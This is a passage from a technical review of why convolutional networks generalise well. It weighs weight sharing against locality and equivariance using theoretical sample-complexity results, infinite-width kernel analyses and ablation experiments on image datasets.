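Both sums run from 1 to d, and each half of the signal consists of d pairs of neighbouring pixels. The target subtracts the square of the second pixel in each pair from the square of the first, adds up these differences within each half, and multiplies the two totals. Wang and Wu also cap the result at a fixed size. The networks use filters of width two with a stride of two, so the first layer processes one pair at a time.

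Up to logarithmic factors, the convolutional network needs about log² d examples, the locally connected one about d, and the fully connected one at least d². For d = 1,024 and base-two logarithms, these come to 100, 1,024 and 1,048,576, ignoring constants. The counts differ because the networks have different things to learn about the target. Nothing in a fully connected network's design or training indicates which pixels form pairs, so it has to deal with the whole set of rotations, which has about d² degrees of freedom. A locally connected network's design fixes the pairs, but it must still learn which pixel counts as positive separately for each of the 2d pairs, whereas a convolutional network learns this once for all of them.

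Weight sharing and locality thus each save a factor of about d, ignoring logarithms. However, Wang and Wu's upper bounds apply to an idealised method that finds the best fit under a penalty on large weights, while their lower bounds apply to gradient descent. They do not prove that gradient descent would find the convolutional network's solution.

Wang and Wu also show that weight sharing can reduce the number of training examples needed even when the target has no translation symmetry. One such target depends on only a few pixels, at unknown positions that may be far apart. To select pixel 4 out of eight, a convolutional network with a stride of two can keep the right-hand pixel of each pair (2, 4, 6 and 8), then the right-hand one again (4 and 8), and finally the left-hand one (4). This takes three filters of two weights each. In general, the number of weights grows with the logarithm of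 the signal's length, d, and about log² d examples are enough.

In an experiment with 400 signals of 4,096 pixels, a six-layer convolutional network learned such functions for both nearby and distant pixels. A small fully connected network and linear regression fitted the training data but failed on new signals. Like the bounds of Behboodi and Cesa, this result points to weight reuse as the source of the gain, which is not the same as equivariance.

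### A signal hidden in one of many patches

In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) object that neither target looks much like a vision task. The label of a cat photograph depends on a local pattern that can appear anywhere against an uninformative background, whereas the label in both targets depends on every pixel. The lower bounds come from interactions between the two halves of the signal. Neither target has a parameter that controls how local the task is.

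In the task designed by Lahoti and colleagues, an image consists of k patches, each with d numbers. The signal is an unknown unit vector w with d entries. Each image contains either w or −w in one randomly chosen patch, and the label is the sign of the signal. Every patch also has Gaussian noise with variance σ².

All three networks have one hidden layer with k units and add up the units' outputs. In the convolutional network, each unit takes one patch as input, and all units share the same d weights. In the locally connected network, each unit also takes one patch but has its own d weights. In the fully connected network, each unit takes the whole image and has its own kd weights. The nonlinear function outputs zero when its input is below a threshold, which lets a network suppress patches that contain only noise.

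To get below a fixed error, the convolutional network needs at most about k + d examples. The locally connected network needs at least on the order of kd and at most about k(k + d), and the fully connected network needs at least on the order of k²d. The table gives these figures for k = 16 patches of d = 25 numbers each, such as 5×5 pixels. The figures leave out constants, logarithms and the noise variance, so only the ratios between them are meaningful.

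| Network | Weights | Examples: at least | Examples: at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 25 | – | 41 |
| Locally connected | 400 | 400 | 656 |
| Fully connected | 6,400 | 6,400 | – |

The lower bounds come from dividing the task into k smaller ones, one for each patch that might contain the signal. Only one example in k helps with any given patch. For a fully connected network, the k possible signals are perpendicular directions in a space of kd dimensions, and learning one gives almost no information about the others. Estimating each direction from noisy examples takes a number of examples proportional to kd, so estimating all k takes a number proportional to k²d. In the locally connected network, each direction lies within a known patch of d dimensions, so the total is proportional to kd. In the convolutional network, every example helps to train the same d weights.

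The extra k in the convolutional network's k + d comes from the start of training. Lahoti and colleagues analyse training in two steps. In the first, the filter does not yet separate the signal patch from the others, so the network learns from the noise in all k patches along with the signal. The resulting rough filter is good enough for the threshold to block the noise patches, so in the second step the network learns from the signal patch alone. They regard the extra k as a product of this analysis and suggest that it may result from using gradient descent.

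In these bounds, weight sharing and locality give the same guaranteed saving. The guaranteed saving from weight sharing is the locally connected network's minimum divided by the convolutional network's maximum, or 400/41. The guaranteed saving from locality is 6,400/656. Both equal kd/(k + d), or about 9.8, and approach k when the patches are large compared with their number.

In experiments with 10 or 20 patches of 10 or 20 numbers each, locally connected networks needed about 10 to 20 times as many examples as convolutional ones to reach a similar error. Fully connected networks needed so many more that it was impractical to measure the number precisely. Unlike Wang and Wu, Lahoti and colleagues prove their upper bounds for a form of gradient descent, so both sides of each comparison concern similar training methods. But the signal always fills exactly one of k non-overlapping patches,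 so it moves only in steps of a whole patch. The even split between weight sharing and locality also follows from the design of the task, which confines the signal to one patch but lets it appear in any of them.

A network can also share weights without being local. In a model from *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (Waber, Piccolo and colleagues, 2026), the filter is as long as the whole signal of d numbers. The target applies an unknown filter at r different shifts, passes each response through a nonlinear function, and adds up the results. Gradient descent is said to have weakly found the filter once some learned set of weights has a definite correlation with one of the filter's shifted copies. For a class of polynomial nonlinear functions, a network without weight sharing needs r times as many examples to reach this point as a network with it, up to logarithmic factors. The saving again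 equals the number of shifts, and locality contributes nothing to it because the filter spans the whole signal.

Waber and colleagues find that training the network that lacks weight sharing on all r shifted copies of every example closes the gap completely. This data augmentation reduces the random variation in gradient descent's weight updates without changing their average direction. Gradient descent can therefore take steps r times as large, though each example requires more computation.

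### Tasks where weight sharing gives no advantage

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, argue that locality is the main reason for convolutional networks' advantage over fully connected ones. In their task, the input is a string of n bits, and the label depends only on k consecutive bits. The position of these bits is the same for every input, but neither the position nor the rule that determines the label from them is known in advance. When k is about log n, gradient descent can train a convolutional network to solve the task, with both the network's size and the number of steps polynomial in n. Gradient descent fails with a fully connected network unless the network is far larger.

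The fully connected network again has difficulty because the order of the inputs makes no difference to its training. Learning a rule about ten consecutive bits is therefore as hard as learning the same rule about ten bits scattered anywhere in the string. A string of 1,000 bits has 991 sets of ten consecutive bits but about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten bits in all. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz use the parity of the bits as their rule, meaning whether an odd number of them are negative. They prove that the gradient is then so small at the start of training that gradient descent gets stuck.

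The proof that the convolutional network succeeds does not use weight sharing, so it also applies to locally connected networks. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested this on sequences of handwritten digits, labelled by the parity of the middle three digits. Convolutional and locally connected networks, with filters three digits wide, did well at every length tested, and the locally connected network clearly outperformed the convolutional one. A fully connected network got worse as the sequences grew longer and was no better than chance at 19 digits. When the label depended instead on the first, middle and last digits, the fully connected network did much better than the other two on short sequences, and all three did poorly on long ones.

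This is good evidence that locality can be enough for a large advantage, but weight sharing can't help on this task because the relevant bits never move, so a filter that detects them is useful in only one place. Lahoti and colleagues let the signal move, and found that weight sharing then helps as much as locality. The disagreement is therefore largely about which task more closely resembles real images. The proof also concerns network size and the course of training, whereas Lahoti and colleagues measure how many training examples are needed. A fully connected network that gradient descent cannot train would fail even with unlimited data.

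The rate at which the error falls as the training set grows is further evidence for locality. In many settings, the error is roughly proportional to n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart studied the exponent β for kernel methods based on convolutional networks, using labels generated by another convolutional model. They found that locality, not translation invariance, determines β, according to a summary in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026).

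The distinction matters most for large training sets. As an illustration, if β is 0.5 and invariance has the same effect as 16 times as many examples, it cuts the error to a quarter, whether there are a thousand examples or a million. If locality instead raises β from 0.1 to 0.5, ten times as many examples reduce the error by a factor of 3.16 rather than 1.26, so the benefit of locality grows with every tenfold increase. This fits the worst-case calculation by Bietti and colleagues, in which the exponent was so small that even a large reduction in the number of examples needed, due to symmetry, barely lowered the error. But kernel methods use a fixed measure of similarity, whereas a neural network learns its own filters, which could change the relative benefits of locality and weight sharing.

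### An exactly solvable model

Mori and Weber themselves study networks that learn their filters, using a teacher-student model in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher network. The input has P positions arranged in a ring, each with D numbers called features. This resembles a deeper layer of a convolutional network, which has few positions but many channels. The features are Gaussian with variance one. Different features are independent, but the same feature has correlation c between any two positions.

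The teacher is a convolutional network with a single filter that covers a few adjacent positions. It applies the filter at all P positions, passes each response through a smooth S-shaped function, and adds up the results. The label is this sum plus random noise with variance σ². One student is convolutional and the other is locally connected, with the same receptive fields but a separate filter at each position. Both learn by gradient descent and use each example for only one step, so the number of steps equals the number of examples.

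When D is very large, a small set of equations describes the whole course of training exactly, using only a few summary quantities such as the overlap between the student's filter and the teacher's. Simulations with 1,000 features already match the equations well.

If the positions are uncorrelated, the convolutional student learns exactly P times as fast as the locally connected student, provided that both start from matching weights and use the same learning rate (the size of the steps in gradient descent). With six positions, the convolutional student has the same error after 10,000 examples as the other has after 60,000. This happens because each example contributes to the shared filter from all P positions, but to each separate filter from only one. Earlier results gave bounds or approximate rates for such savings, but here the entire training curves coincide once time is rescaled.

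The factor is P whenever the students' filters are at least as wide as the teacher's. At the greatest width, every unit takes the whole input, so the locally connected student is effectively fully connected. As in the model of Waber and colleagues, the saving from weight sharing does not depend on locality.

Mori and Weber measured the effect of locality by giving the convolutional student a filter wider than the teacher's. The number of examples the student needs is proportional to D when its filter is the same width as the teacher's, and to D log D when it is wider. They found this by solving the equations numerically, not by a proof.

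The logarithm comes from how long training takes to break a tie between equivalent solutions. If the teacher's filter is one position wide and the student's is three, the teacher's weights fit into the student's filter on the left, in the centre or on the right. All three placements give the same output, because the network adds up the responses from every position. Early in training, the student's filter overlaps with all three solutions. It soon settles into a mixture of them that is symmetric between left and right, and the error stops falling. Only the small asymmetry in the random starting weights, of order 1/√D, can break the tie. This asymmetry grows in proportion to e^(κα), where α is the number of examples per feature and κ is a constant. It becomes large when e^(κα) is about √D, at α = ln D/(2κ). Going from a thousand features to a million therefore doubles the length of the plateau,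 measured in examples per feature.

This penalty is much smaller than the one in Lahoti and colleagues' task, where losing locality multiplied the number of examples needed by about k. But the losses differ somewhat, because Mori and Weber's student shares its weights and only has a filter that is too wide, whereas the fully connected network in the other task has to find the signal separately in every patch.

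### When positions are correlated

All the results so far on networks trained with and without weight sharing assume that the noise at different positions is independent, but nearby parts of a photograph tend to be alike. In Mori and Weber's model, correlation between positions can reduce the advantage of weight sharing or reverse it. With four positions and a correlation of 0.5, the locally connected student learned faster than the convolutional one at the same learning rate, even without rescaling time.

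Part of the reason is that the convolutional student applies the same wrong filter to similar inputs, so it tends to make similar errors at all positions, and these accumulate in the sum. The locally connected student has a different error in each filter, and these errors partly cancel. The convolutional student therefore starts from a larger error when c is above zero.

The same effect appears at the end of training. Because the labels are noisy, each step of gradient descent disturbs the weights slightly, and with a constant learning rate the error settles at a level above zero. Mori and Weber calculated this noise floor for a small learning rate η:

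E(convolutional) = (ησ²/π) · [P/√(1 + 2T) + P(P − 1)c/√((1 + T)² − T²c²)]

E(locally connected) = (ησ²/π) · P/√(1 + 2T)

Here T is the average squared weight in the teacher's filter. When c is zero, the second term in the upper formula disappears and the floors are equal. For P = 6, T = 1 and c = 0.5, the first term is 6/√3 ≈ 3.46 and the second is 15/√3.75 ≈ 7.75. The convolutional student's floor is therefore proportional to 11.21 and the locally connected student's to 3.46, so at the same learning rate the convolutional error is about 3.2 times as large. The gap widens with the number of positions, because the second term grows roughly as P² and the first as P.

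However, comparing the students at equal learning rates is unfair, because both noise floors are proportional to the learning rate and the convolutional student can train faster even at a lower one. In Mori and Weber's equations for the last stage of training, with filters one position wide and the same values of P, T and c, the convolutional student's remaining error shrinks about 35 times as fast as the slowest part of the locally connected student's. This slowest part consists of differences between the separate filters. When all positions receive similar inputs, one filter can compensate for another's errors, so the examples do little to correct either. A single shared filter has no such differences. The convolutional student could cut its learning rate by a factor of 3.2, which would lower its noise floor to the locally connected student's, and still approach that floor about 11 times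 as fast.

Mori and Weber then compared the two students, using the best constant learning rate for each given the number of examples available. The locally connected student had the lower error when training was short and correlation was strong, but the convolutional student did better after long training. The best learning rate for the convolutional student was lower whenever the positions were correlated. An approximate formula for the point where the convolutional student takes the lead agrees well with the numerical results. For four positions, filters one position wide, T = σ² = 1 and c = 0.5, the formula gives about two examples per feature, or about 2,000 examples for 1,000 features.

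The S-shaped function makes the calculations tractable, but the main effects do not depend on it. Simulations with ReLU gave the same pattern: the P-fold speed-up held for uncorrelated positions and failed for correlated ones, and correlation raised only the convolutional student's noise floor. A more serious simplification is that every pair of positions is equally correlated in the cases Mori and Weber worked out, whereas in photographs the correlation weakens with distance. Their general equations allow for this, but they have not yet solved them for such inputs. The model also excludes repeated passes through the same images, which are usual in real training, so it cannot show whether weight sharing protects a network from memorising a small training set.

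## Does equivariance matter in infinitely wide networks?

A convolutional network can be exactly equivariant without this affecting its predictions. The networks that Mori and Weber solved have a single filter at each position, but there is also an exact theory of the opposite extreme, in which the number of channels grows without limit. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, proved that in this limit a convolutional network without pooling is the same model as a locally connected network, which does not share weights. Removing weight sharing then has no effect on generalisation, whereas the strong form of the equivariance explanation predicts that generalisation would get much worse. How much this matters depends on how closely real networks resemble the limit.

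### From a random network to a table of similarities

An untrained network with random weights is a random function that assigns a number to every image. This number is a sum of contributions from the channels of the last hidden layer, each multiplied by its own random weights. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent contributions of similar size follows a Gaussian distribution. The outputs for several images follow a joint Gaussian distribution, in which two outputs are strongly correlated if their images produce similar channel responses.

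A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. If its mean is zero, the covariance of its outputs for every pair of images fully determines it. These covariances form a kernel, a table of similarities like those in the kernel methods above. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) derived the kernel for deep fully connected networks, and Novak and colleagues did the same for convolutional ones. The random weights need not be Gaussian. According to *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (2026), it is enough that they are independent, have mean zero and are not too prone to extreme values.

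Bayesian training amounts to keeping only the random networks that fit the training labels and averaging their predictions. For a Gaussian process, this average has a simple formula:

prediction = kᵀ K⁻¹ t

Here K is the table of similarities between training images, k lists the new image's similarities to the training images, and t lists the training labels. The prediction depends on the images only through these similarities, so two architectures that give the same similarities make the same predictions.

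### Why weight sharing drops out

To compute the table, Novak and colleagues work upwards through the layers. Let K_{α,α′}(x, x′) be the response at position α in image x times the response at position α′ in image x′, averaged over a layer's channels. In the next layer, each unit multiplies responses by filter weights and adds them up. Because the weights are independent and have mean zero, the only products that survive averaging are those in which the same weight appears twice. For a filter with 2k + 1 weights, the covariance of two such totals is

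σ_b² + σ_w²/(2k + 1) · Σ_β K_{α+β, α′+β}(x, x′),

where β runs from −k to k, and σ_b² and σ_w² set the variances of the biases and weights. If α and α′ are the same position, every term in the sum also compares the two images at a single position. The nonlinear function changes the values but does not mix in other positions. The same-position similarities in the top layer therefore depend only on same-position similarities between pixels.

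Without pooling, the output layer has separate random weights for each of the d positions, so the products of responses at different positions again average to zero. The final similarity is

K(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/d) · Σ_α K_{α,α}(x, x′).

Removing weight sharing does not change this calculation. A locally connected network still applies the same filter to both images at any given position, so the same-position similarities do not change. Only the similarities between different positions change, and the output does not use them.

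Global average pooling replaces the last sum with one over all pairs of positions:

K(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/d²) · Σ_α Σ_α′ K_{α,α′}(x, x′)

Similarities between different positions now count, so weight sharing matters again. The kernel also takes much more computation, because comparing two 32×32 images involves 1,048,576 pairs of positions instead of 1,024 positions.

To see the difference, we can compare a signal of four pixels, one white (1) and three black (0), with a copy shifted by one place. The network has one layer of one-weight filters, no biases and a symmetric S-shaped activation function, so only the white pixel produces a response. We assume that the average square of this response and σ_w² are both 1.

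| Output layer | Similarity to itself | Similarity to shifted copy |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 1/4 | 0 |
| Global average pooling | 1/16 | 1/16 |

If the only training example is the original signal, with label 1, the prediction for the shifted copy is the similarity between the two signals divided by the original's similarity to itself. This gives 0 without pooling and 1 with it. Every network in the unpooled collection is equivariant, since its responses move with the white pixel. But the output weights at the new position are independent of those at the old one, so among the networks that fit the training example, the predictions for the shifted copy average to zero.

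In a locally connected network, the filters at different positions are independent too. Pooling then gives similarities of 1/16 and 0, which lead to the same predictions as no pooling.

### Test errors on CIFAR-10

Novak and colleagues compared the infinite-width limits of networks with trained finite networks on CIFAR-10, using 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for choosing the best model of each type and 10,000 for testing. The table gives test errors for models that fit the training set perfectly.

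| Model | Trained network | Infinite limit |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, with pooling | 14.85% | 22.57% |
| Convolutional, no pooling, large learning rate | 24.76% | 32.86% |
| Convolutional, no pooling, small learning rate | 33.31% | 32.86% |
| Fully connected | 45.52% | 41.06% |

In the infinite-width limit, the unpooled convolutional network's error is 8.2 points lower than the fully connected network's. A locally connected network, which doesn't share weights, has the same limit, so weight sharing cannot explain this gain. Pooling lowers the error by another 10.3 points, and this gain does depend on weight sharing. Somewhat more than half of the total advantage therefore requires both weight sharing and pooling. The fraction could be larger, because Novak and colleagues chose the best of many unpooled limits but evaluated only one pooled limit, after publication.

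The trained networks without pooling are the best place to look for an effect of equivariance alone. With a small learning rate, their error was close to that of the infinite-width limit, but with a large one it was 8.1 percentage points lower. This improvement occurred only with ReLU. With an S-shaped activation function, the best trained network had an error of 33.31% whatever the learning rate.

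Novak and colleagues found no such gap between trained networks and their limits for fully connected or locally connected networks. They conjectured that equivariance helps convolutional networks with finitely many channels when they are trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of examples at each step. But the researchers did not test finite networks with Bayesian training, so their trained networks differed from the limit in both width and training method. They acknowledged that separating the two effects needed more work. The comparison with locally connected networks is also weakened because those networks had 32 channels and the convolutional ones had 1,024.

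The comparison also depends on whether the networks must fit the training set perfectly. Without this requirement, the error of the unpooled network with a large learning rate fell from 24.76% to 17.64%, not far above the pooled network's 14.85%.

### Correlated weights

Infinite width is not by itself what makes weight sharing irrelevant. Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk (2021), in *Correlated weights in infinite limits of deep convolutional neural networks*, traced the effect to the assumption that all the random weights are independent. If the output weights at positions p and p′ have covariance C_{p,p′}, the similarity for a network with one hidden layer becomes

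K(x, x′) = Σ_p Σ_p′ C_{p,p′} · k(patch at p in x, patch at p′ in x′),

where k is the similarity between two patches. Independent weights make C zero except where p = p′, which gives the locally connected limit. Perfectly correlated weights make all its entries equal, which gives global average pooling. Between these extremes, the correlation can decrease with distance, so that a small shift changes the output less than a large one.

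Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk tested such limits on subsets of CIFAR-10 with up to 10,240 images. For two deep architectures, the best results came when the correlation between output weights decreased over a distance of about 17 positions. By their formula, the correlation is then 0.995 between neighbouring positions and 0.52 between positions 16 apart. In a 14-layer network whose last feature maps were 32×32, this performed modestly but consistently better than full pooling, and the improvement grew with the size of the training set. Complete invariance was therefore slightly too strong an assumption for these photographs, though much better than independence.

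Trained networks do not have independent weights either. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) found strong correlations between weights in the same 3×3 filter of a trained 20-layer convolutional network. This is another reason to doubt that independent random weights are a good model of a trained network, although the finding concerns weights within filters rather than the output weights that matter most in the experiment above.

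### Finite width or gradient descent?

Gradient descent with small steps does not restore the effect of equivariance in an infinitely wide network. With the usual scaling of the weights, such a network behaves like a kernel method whose measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel, stays fixed during training. For convolutional networks without pooling, this kernel also depends only on similarities between two images at the same position.

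*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) studied why trained networks perform differently from their infinite-width limits. With a small learning rate, an unpooled convolutional network with 512 channels per layer had a test error of 39.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 33.2% for its neural tangent kernel. A penalty on large weights lowered the network's error only to 38.7%. Combining the penalty with early stopping lowered it to 24.2%, and allowing a large learning rate as well lowered it to 22.5%. In this set-up, the network could therefore beat the kernel without a large learning rate, and adding one lowered the error less than adding early stopping did.

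Lee and colleagues also shifted the test images to see whether these networks used their equivariance. A wide unpooled convolutional network lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one. A narrower network with 128 channels, trained with a penalty on large weights, lost accuracy much more slowly, and a pooled network was the most robust. The narrower network differed in both width and training, so this test does not separate their effects either. Lee and colleagues concluded that equivariance helps only far from the infinite limit, and noted that LeCun's 1989 networks, which had benefited from weight sharing, were extremely small.

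Data augmentation nearly made up for the lack of pooling. With flipped and slightly shifted training images and the best training settings, the convolutional network's error was 14.4% without pooling and 13.3% with it, compared with 30.7% for a fully connected network. Lee and colleagues suggest that the network without pooling can use its equivariance to learn invariance from the data.

Finite width can make weight sharing matter even without gradient descent, according to a calculation by Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues (2023), in *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning*. They considered Bayesian training of a network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, and let the number of channels and the number of training images grow in a fixed ratio. The similarity between two images is then proportional to

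Σ_i Σ_j Q_ij K_ij(x, x′),

where i and j are positions and the training data determine the matrix Q. If there are far more channels than training images, Q is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so only same-position similarities remain. With fewer channels, the other entries can take non-zero values, so the network can learn which positions to compare. If all the entries became equal, the similarities would be those of a pooled network, up to scale.

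For a 28×28 image divided into four patches of 14×14 pixels, Q has 4×4 entries. In a fully connected network with one hidden layer, a single number replaces Q and rescales the whole table. Changing the variance of the random weights would have the same effect, so a finite network of this kind cannot do better than the best infinite one. Locally connected networks cannot learn to compare positions in this way either.

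This partly answers the question Novak and colleagues left open, because finite width is enough for weight sharing to have an effect. By this measure, practical networks are far from the infinite-width limit, since the widest convolutional networks in Novak and colleagues' main comparison had about one channel for every 44 training images. But the calculation covers only networks with one hidden layer and relies on an approximation that Aiudi and colleagues justify informally. It shows one way weight sharing could help, but not how much of the gap in test error this effect explains.

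### When training makes use of shared filters

In *Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning*, Xiao and Pennington (2022) tested networks on images altered in a way that affects only networks that compare positions. Each pixel in a colour image is a point in a three-dimensional space of red, green and blue. They rotated this space differently at each pixel, using the same set of random rotations for every image. The rotations preserve the inner product of two images' pixels at the same position, so they affect neither the unpooled infinite limit nor a locally connected network. Rotating whole images makes no difference to fully connected networks for much the same reason. The rotations do affect a finite convolutional network, because it applies the same filter at every position and the colours are now encoded differently at each one.

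On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the unpooled infinite limit had an error of 33%, and the finite network, trained with a large learning rate and a penalty on large weights, had an error of 22%. On the scrambled images, the limit's error was still 33%. The finite network did far worse than the limit on these images, but its error fell towards the limit's as the number of channels grew. On ordinary images, the finite network's error rose towards the limit's once it had more than about 64 or 128 channels per layer. This is strong evidence that the finite network's advantage over the limit came from using the same filters at every position.

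Trained networks did not always outperform the infinite limit. In five runs with 64 channels, four networks had validation errors of 21% or 22%, but the fifth had 32%, about the same as the infinite limit. Xiao and Pennington suggest that successful training moves the output weights towards an approximation of pooling, and they found that the better unpooled networks made predictions more like those of pooled networks.

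The size of the training set mattered too. With fewer than about 10,000 images, the unpooled convolutional network did about as well on ordinary images as on scrambled ones, so it was gaining little from weight sharing. With more images, its error on ordinary images began to fall faster. This did not happen with scrambled images, with a locally connected network or in the infinite limit. The counting argument predicts that equivariance helps when examples are scarce, but in this experiment a network without pooling needed thousands of examples before it benefited from equivariance.

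In Mori and Weber's model, by contrast, weight sharing can help from the start, because the output weights are fixed and equal, so the networks do not have to learn to pool.

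## What happens when weight sharing is removed, relaxed or learned?

Researchers can measure what weight sharing contributes on real images by removing it from a convolutional network and keeping the rest of the design. This produces a locally connected network, and removing locality as well produces a fully connected one. If the strong form of the equivariance explanation is right, removing weight sharing should cause most of the loss in generalisation.

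### Small images

In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) made both changes to a deep and a shallow network. The deep network has eight convolutional layers, and the shallow one has a single convolutional layer with 9×9 filters. Both end with two fully connected layers. Neyshabur chose the widths so that the fully connected version of each network had about 256 million weights, and added a plain fully connected network with two hidden layers of equal width.

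The networks were trained on three datasets of 32×32 colour images: CIFAR-10, with ten classes of objects, CIFAR-100, with a hundred, and SVHN, with house numbers cropped from street photographs. Training lasted 400 or 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set), with heavy data augmentation. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10, 400 epochs | CIFAR-10, 4,000 | CIFAR-100, 400 | CIFAR-100, 4,000 | SVHN, 400 | SVHN, 4,000 |
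|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, convolutional | 1.45 | 88.84 | 89.79 | 63.73 | 62.26 | 95.65 | 95.86 |
| Deep, locally connected | 3.42 | 86.13 | 86.07 | 58.58 | 55.71 | 95.71 | 95.85 |
| Deep, fully connected | 256 | 64.78 | 63.62 | 36.61 | 35.51 | 92.52 | 90.97 |
| Shallow, convolutional | 138 | 84.14 | 87.05 | 59.48 | 62.51 | 92.34 | 93.38 |
| Shallow, locally connected | 147 | 81.52 | 85.86 | 56.64 | 62.03 | 92.51 | 93.98 |
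| Shallow, fully connected | 256 | 72.77 | 78.63 | 47.72 | 51.43 | 88.64 | 91.80 |
| Plain fully connected | 256 | 69.19 | 75.12 | 44.95 | 50.75 | 85.98 | 86.02 |

In the deep network after 4,000 epochs of training, removing weight sharing lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.7 points, and also removing locality lowered it by about 22 more. On SVHN, removing weight sharing made no difference. Neyshabur concluded that the main benefit of convolutions comes from local connectivity.

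The deep networks exaggerate the contrast, because depth made the fully connected network worse. If we compare the best CIFAR-10 result for each type of network, regardless of depth and training time, weight sharing adds 3.7 points and locality adds 7.5. Locality also adds more than weight sharing on the other two datasets.

Other features of the design limited the effect that weight sharing could have. Neither network ends in global pooling, so neither has built-in translation invariance. The fully connected version was limited to 256 million weights, which allowed only 15 channels in the first layer of the deep network. In the shallow network, the convolutional layer has fewer than 40,000 of the 138 million weights, and nearly all the rest are in fully connected layers that appear in all three versions. The experiment also has no network with shared, image-sized filters, so it measures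 the value of locality only in networks without weight sharing.

Locality also helps networks that learn very little. *Biologically plausible deep learning* (2019) tested networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of 28×28 images of handwritten digits. It reports that restricting the hidden units to small patches lowered the test error for every method of setting their weights, even when those weights were random and never changed.

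### Large images

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, compared locally connected and convolutional networks as part of a study of how a brain might learn. Neurons at different places have no known way of keeping their connections identical, so a brain could be locally connected but not convolutional. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Bartunov and colleagues found only a small gap between the two kinds of network, and suggested that weight sharing was unnecessary if the learning method was good enough. They also trained both kinds with the same standard method on ImageNet, a much harder test with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. There, the locally connected network's top prediction was wrong for 71.4% of test images and the convolutional network's for 63.9%.

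Both figures are poor for ImageNet. Bartunov and colleagues chose the architecture to suit other learning methods, cut the number of channels to save memory and removed all pooling.

Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, repeated the comparison with a better design, the residual network, in which shortcuts add a layer's input to its output. They trained an 18-layer version with half the usual number of channels for 200 epochs on randomly cropped and flipped images. The convolutional network classified 63.5% of test images correctly and the locally connected one 46.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the 16.8-point gap is too large to be due to chance differences in the starting weights.

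Much of this loss came from the first layer. When Pogodin and colleagues made that layer convolutional and left the others locally connected, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 52.2%. The first layer has the most positions, so without weight sharing it has the most separate filters to learn.

Such tests are rare because locally connected networks need so much memory. A layer that computes outputs at every position of a 224×224 image needs 50,176 sets of filters. In a 2024 comparison of all three types of network, described in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), networks with more built-in structure needed less data to reach a given performance. Locally connected networks still did worse than convolutional ones at scale.

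An experiment on artificial data suggests why the gap might grow as tasks get harder. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025), networks learn sequences generated by several levels of hidden variables, and their error falls in steps as they learn each level in turn. A locally connected network took about as long as a convolutional one to reach the first two steps, but it needed noticeably more training for the third and even more for the fourth. Weight sharing would therefore help little on a task that needs only simple local patterns.

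The results from Bartunov and colleagues and from Pogodin and colleagues show that Neyshabur's small gap does not hold for larger images and better networks. They do not show that weight sharing matters more than locality on ImageNet, because neither group trained a fully connected network on it.

### Shifted images instead of shared weights

In Waber and colleagues' model, training on shifted copies fully made up for the lack of weight sharing. Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019) tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Learning in the Machine*. Their networks had three convolutional or locally connected layers, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. They shifted each training image by a random amount, up to a limit between 0% and 99% of its width and height.

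The table gives median accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 images that the networks had not trained on. In the last two columns, those images are shifted by up to 25%.

| Largest shift in training | Convolutional | Locally connected | Convolutional, shifted test | Locally connected, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 64.7 | 44.5 | 43.3 |
| 20% | 77.3 | 73.2 | 70.5 | 65.3 |
| 40% | 76.9 | 70.5 | 74.3 | 68.0 |

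Ott and colleagues concluded that locally connected networks can match convolutional ones when they train on shifted images, but this is true only if the convolutional network trains without shifts. A locally connected network trained with shifts of up to 20% beat a convolutional network trained without them, by 73.2% to 67.1%. When both networks trained with the same level of augmentation, the convolutional network was always ahead on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and the gap grew from 2.4 points without shifts to 6.4 points with shifts of up to 40%. The differences were much smaller on MNIST, where the convolutional network scored 99.3% and the locally connected one 99.2% with shifts of up to 10%.

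More surprisingly, when the training images were not shifted (first row of the table), the convolutional network handled shifted test images hardly better than the locally connected one, and both lost more than 20 points. On MNIST, the locally connected network was slightly ahead, at 37.2% against 36.7%. Like the zip-code network of Le Cun and colleagues, these networks have no global pooling, and without it weight sharing barely helped them extrapolate to new positions.

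Training on shifted images made the separate filters more alike. Ott and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and measured the distance between the weights of filters one or four positions apart. This distance grew during training without shifted images but shrank with them, and larger shifts made it shrink more. Rotating the images did not have this effect, and adding noise had only a weak effect, at very high noise levels. Networks can therefore learn approximate weight sharing from shifted data.

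Pogodin and colleagues trained locally connected networks on batches containing up to 16 differently shifted copies of each picture, so that filters at different positions received the same pattern at nearly the same time. On CIFAR-10, with a 20-layer residual network, ordinary random cropping left a gap of 7.4 points, and using 16 copies reduced it to 3.3. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the gap fell from 9.0 points to 4.6. Training the locally connected network four to eight times as long on single copies, with a lower learning rate, did not help.

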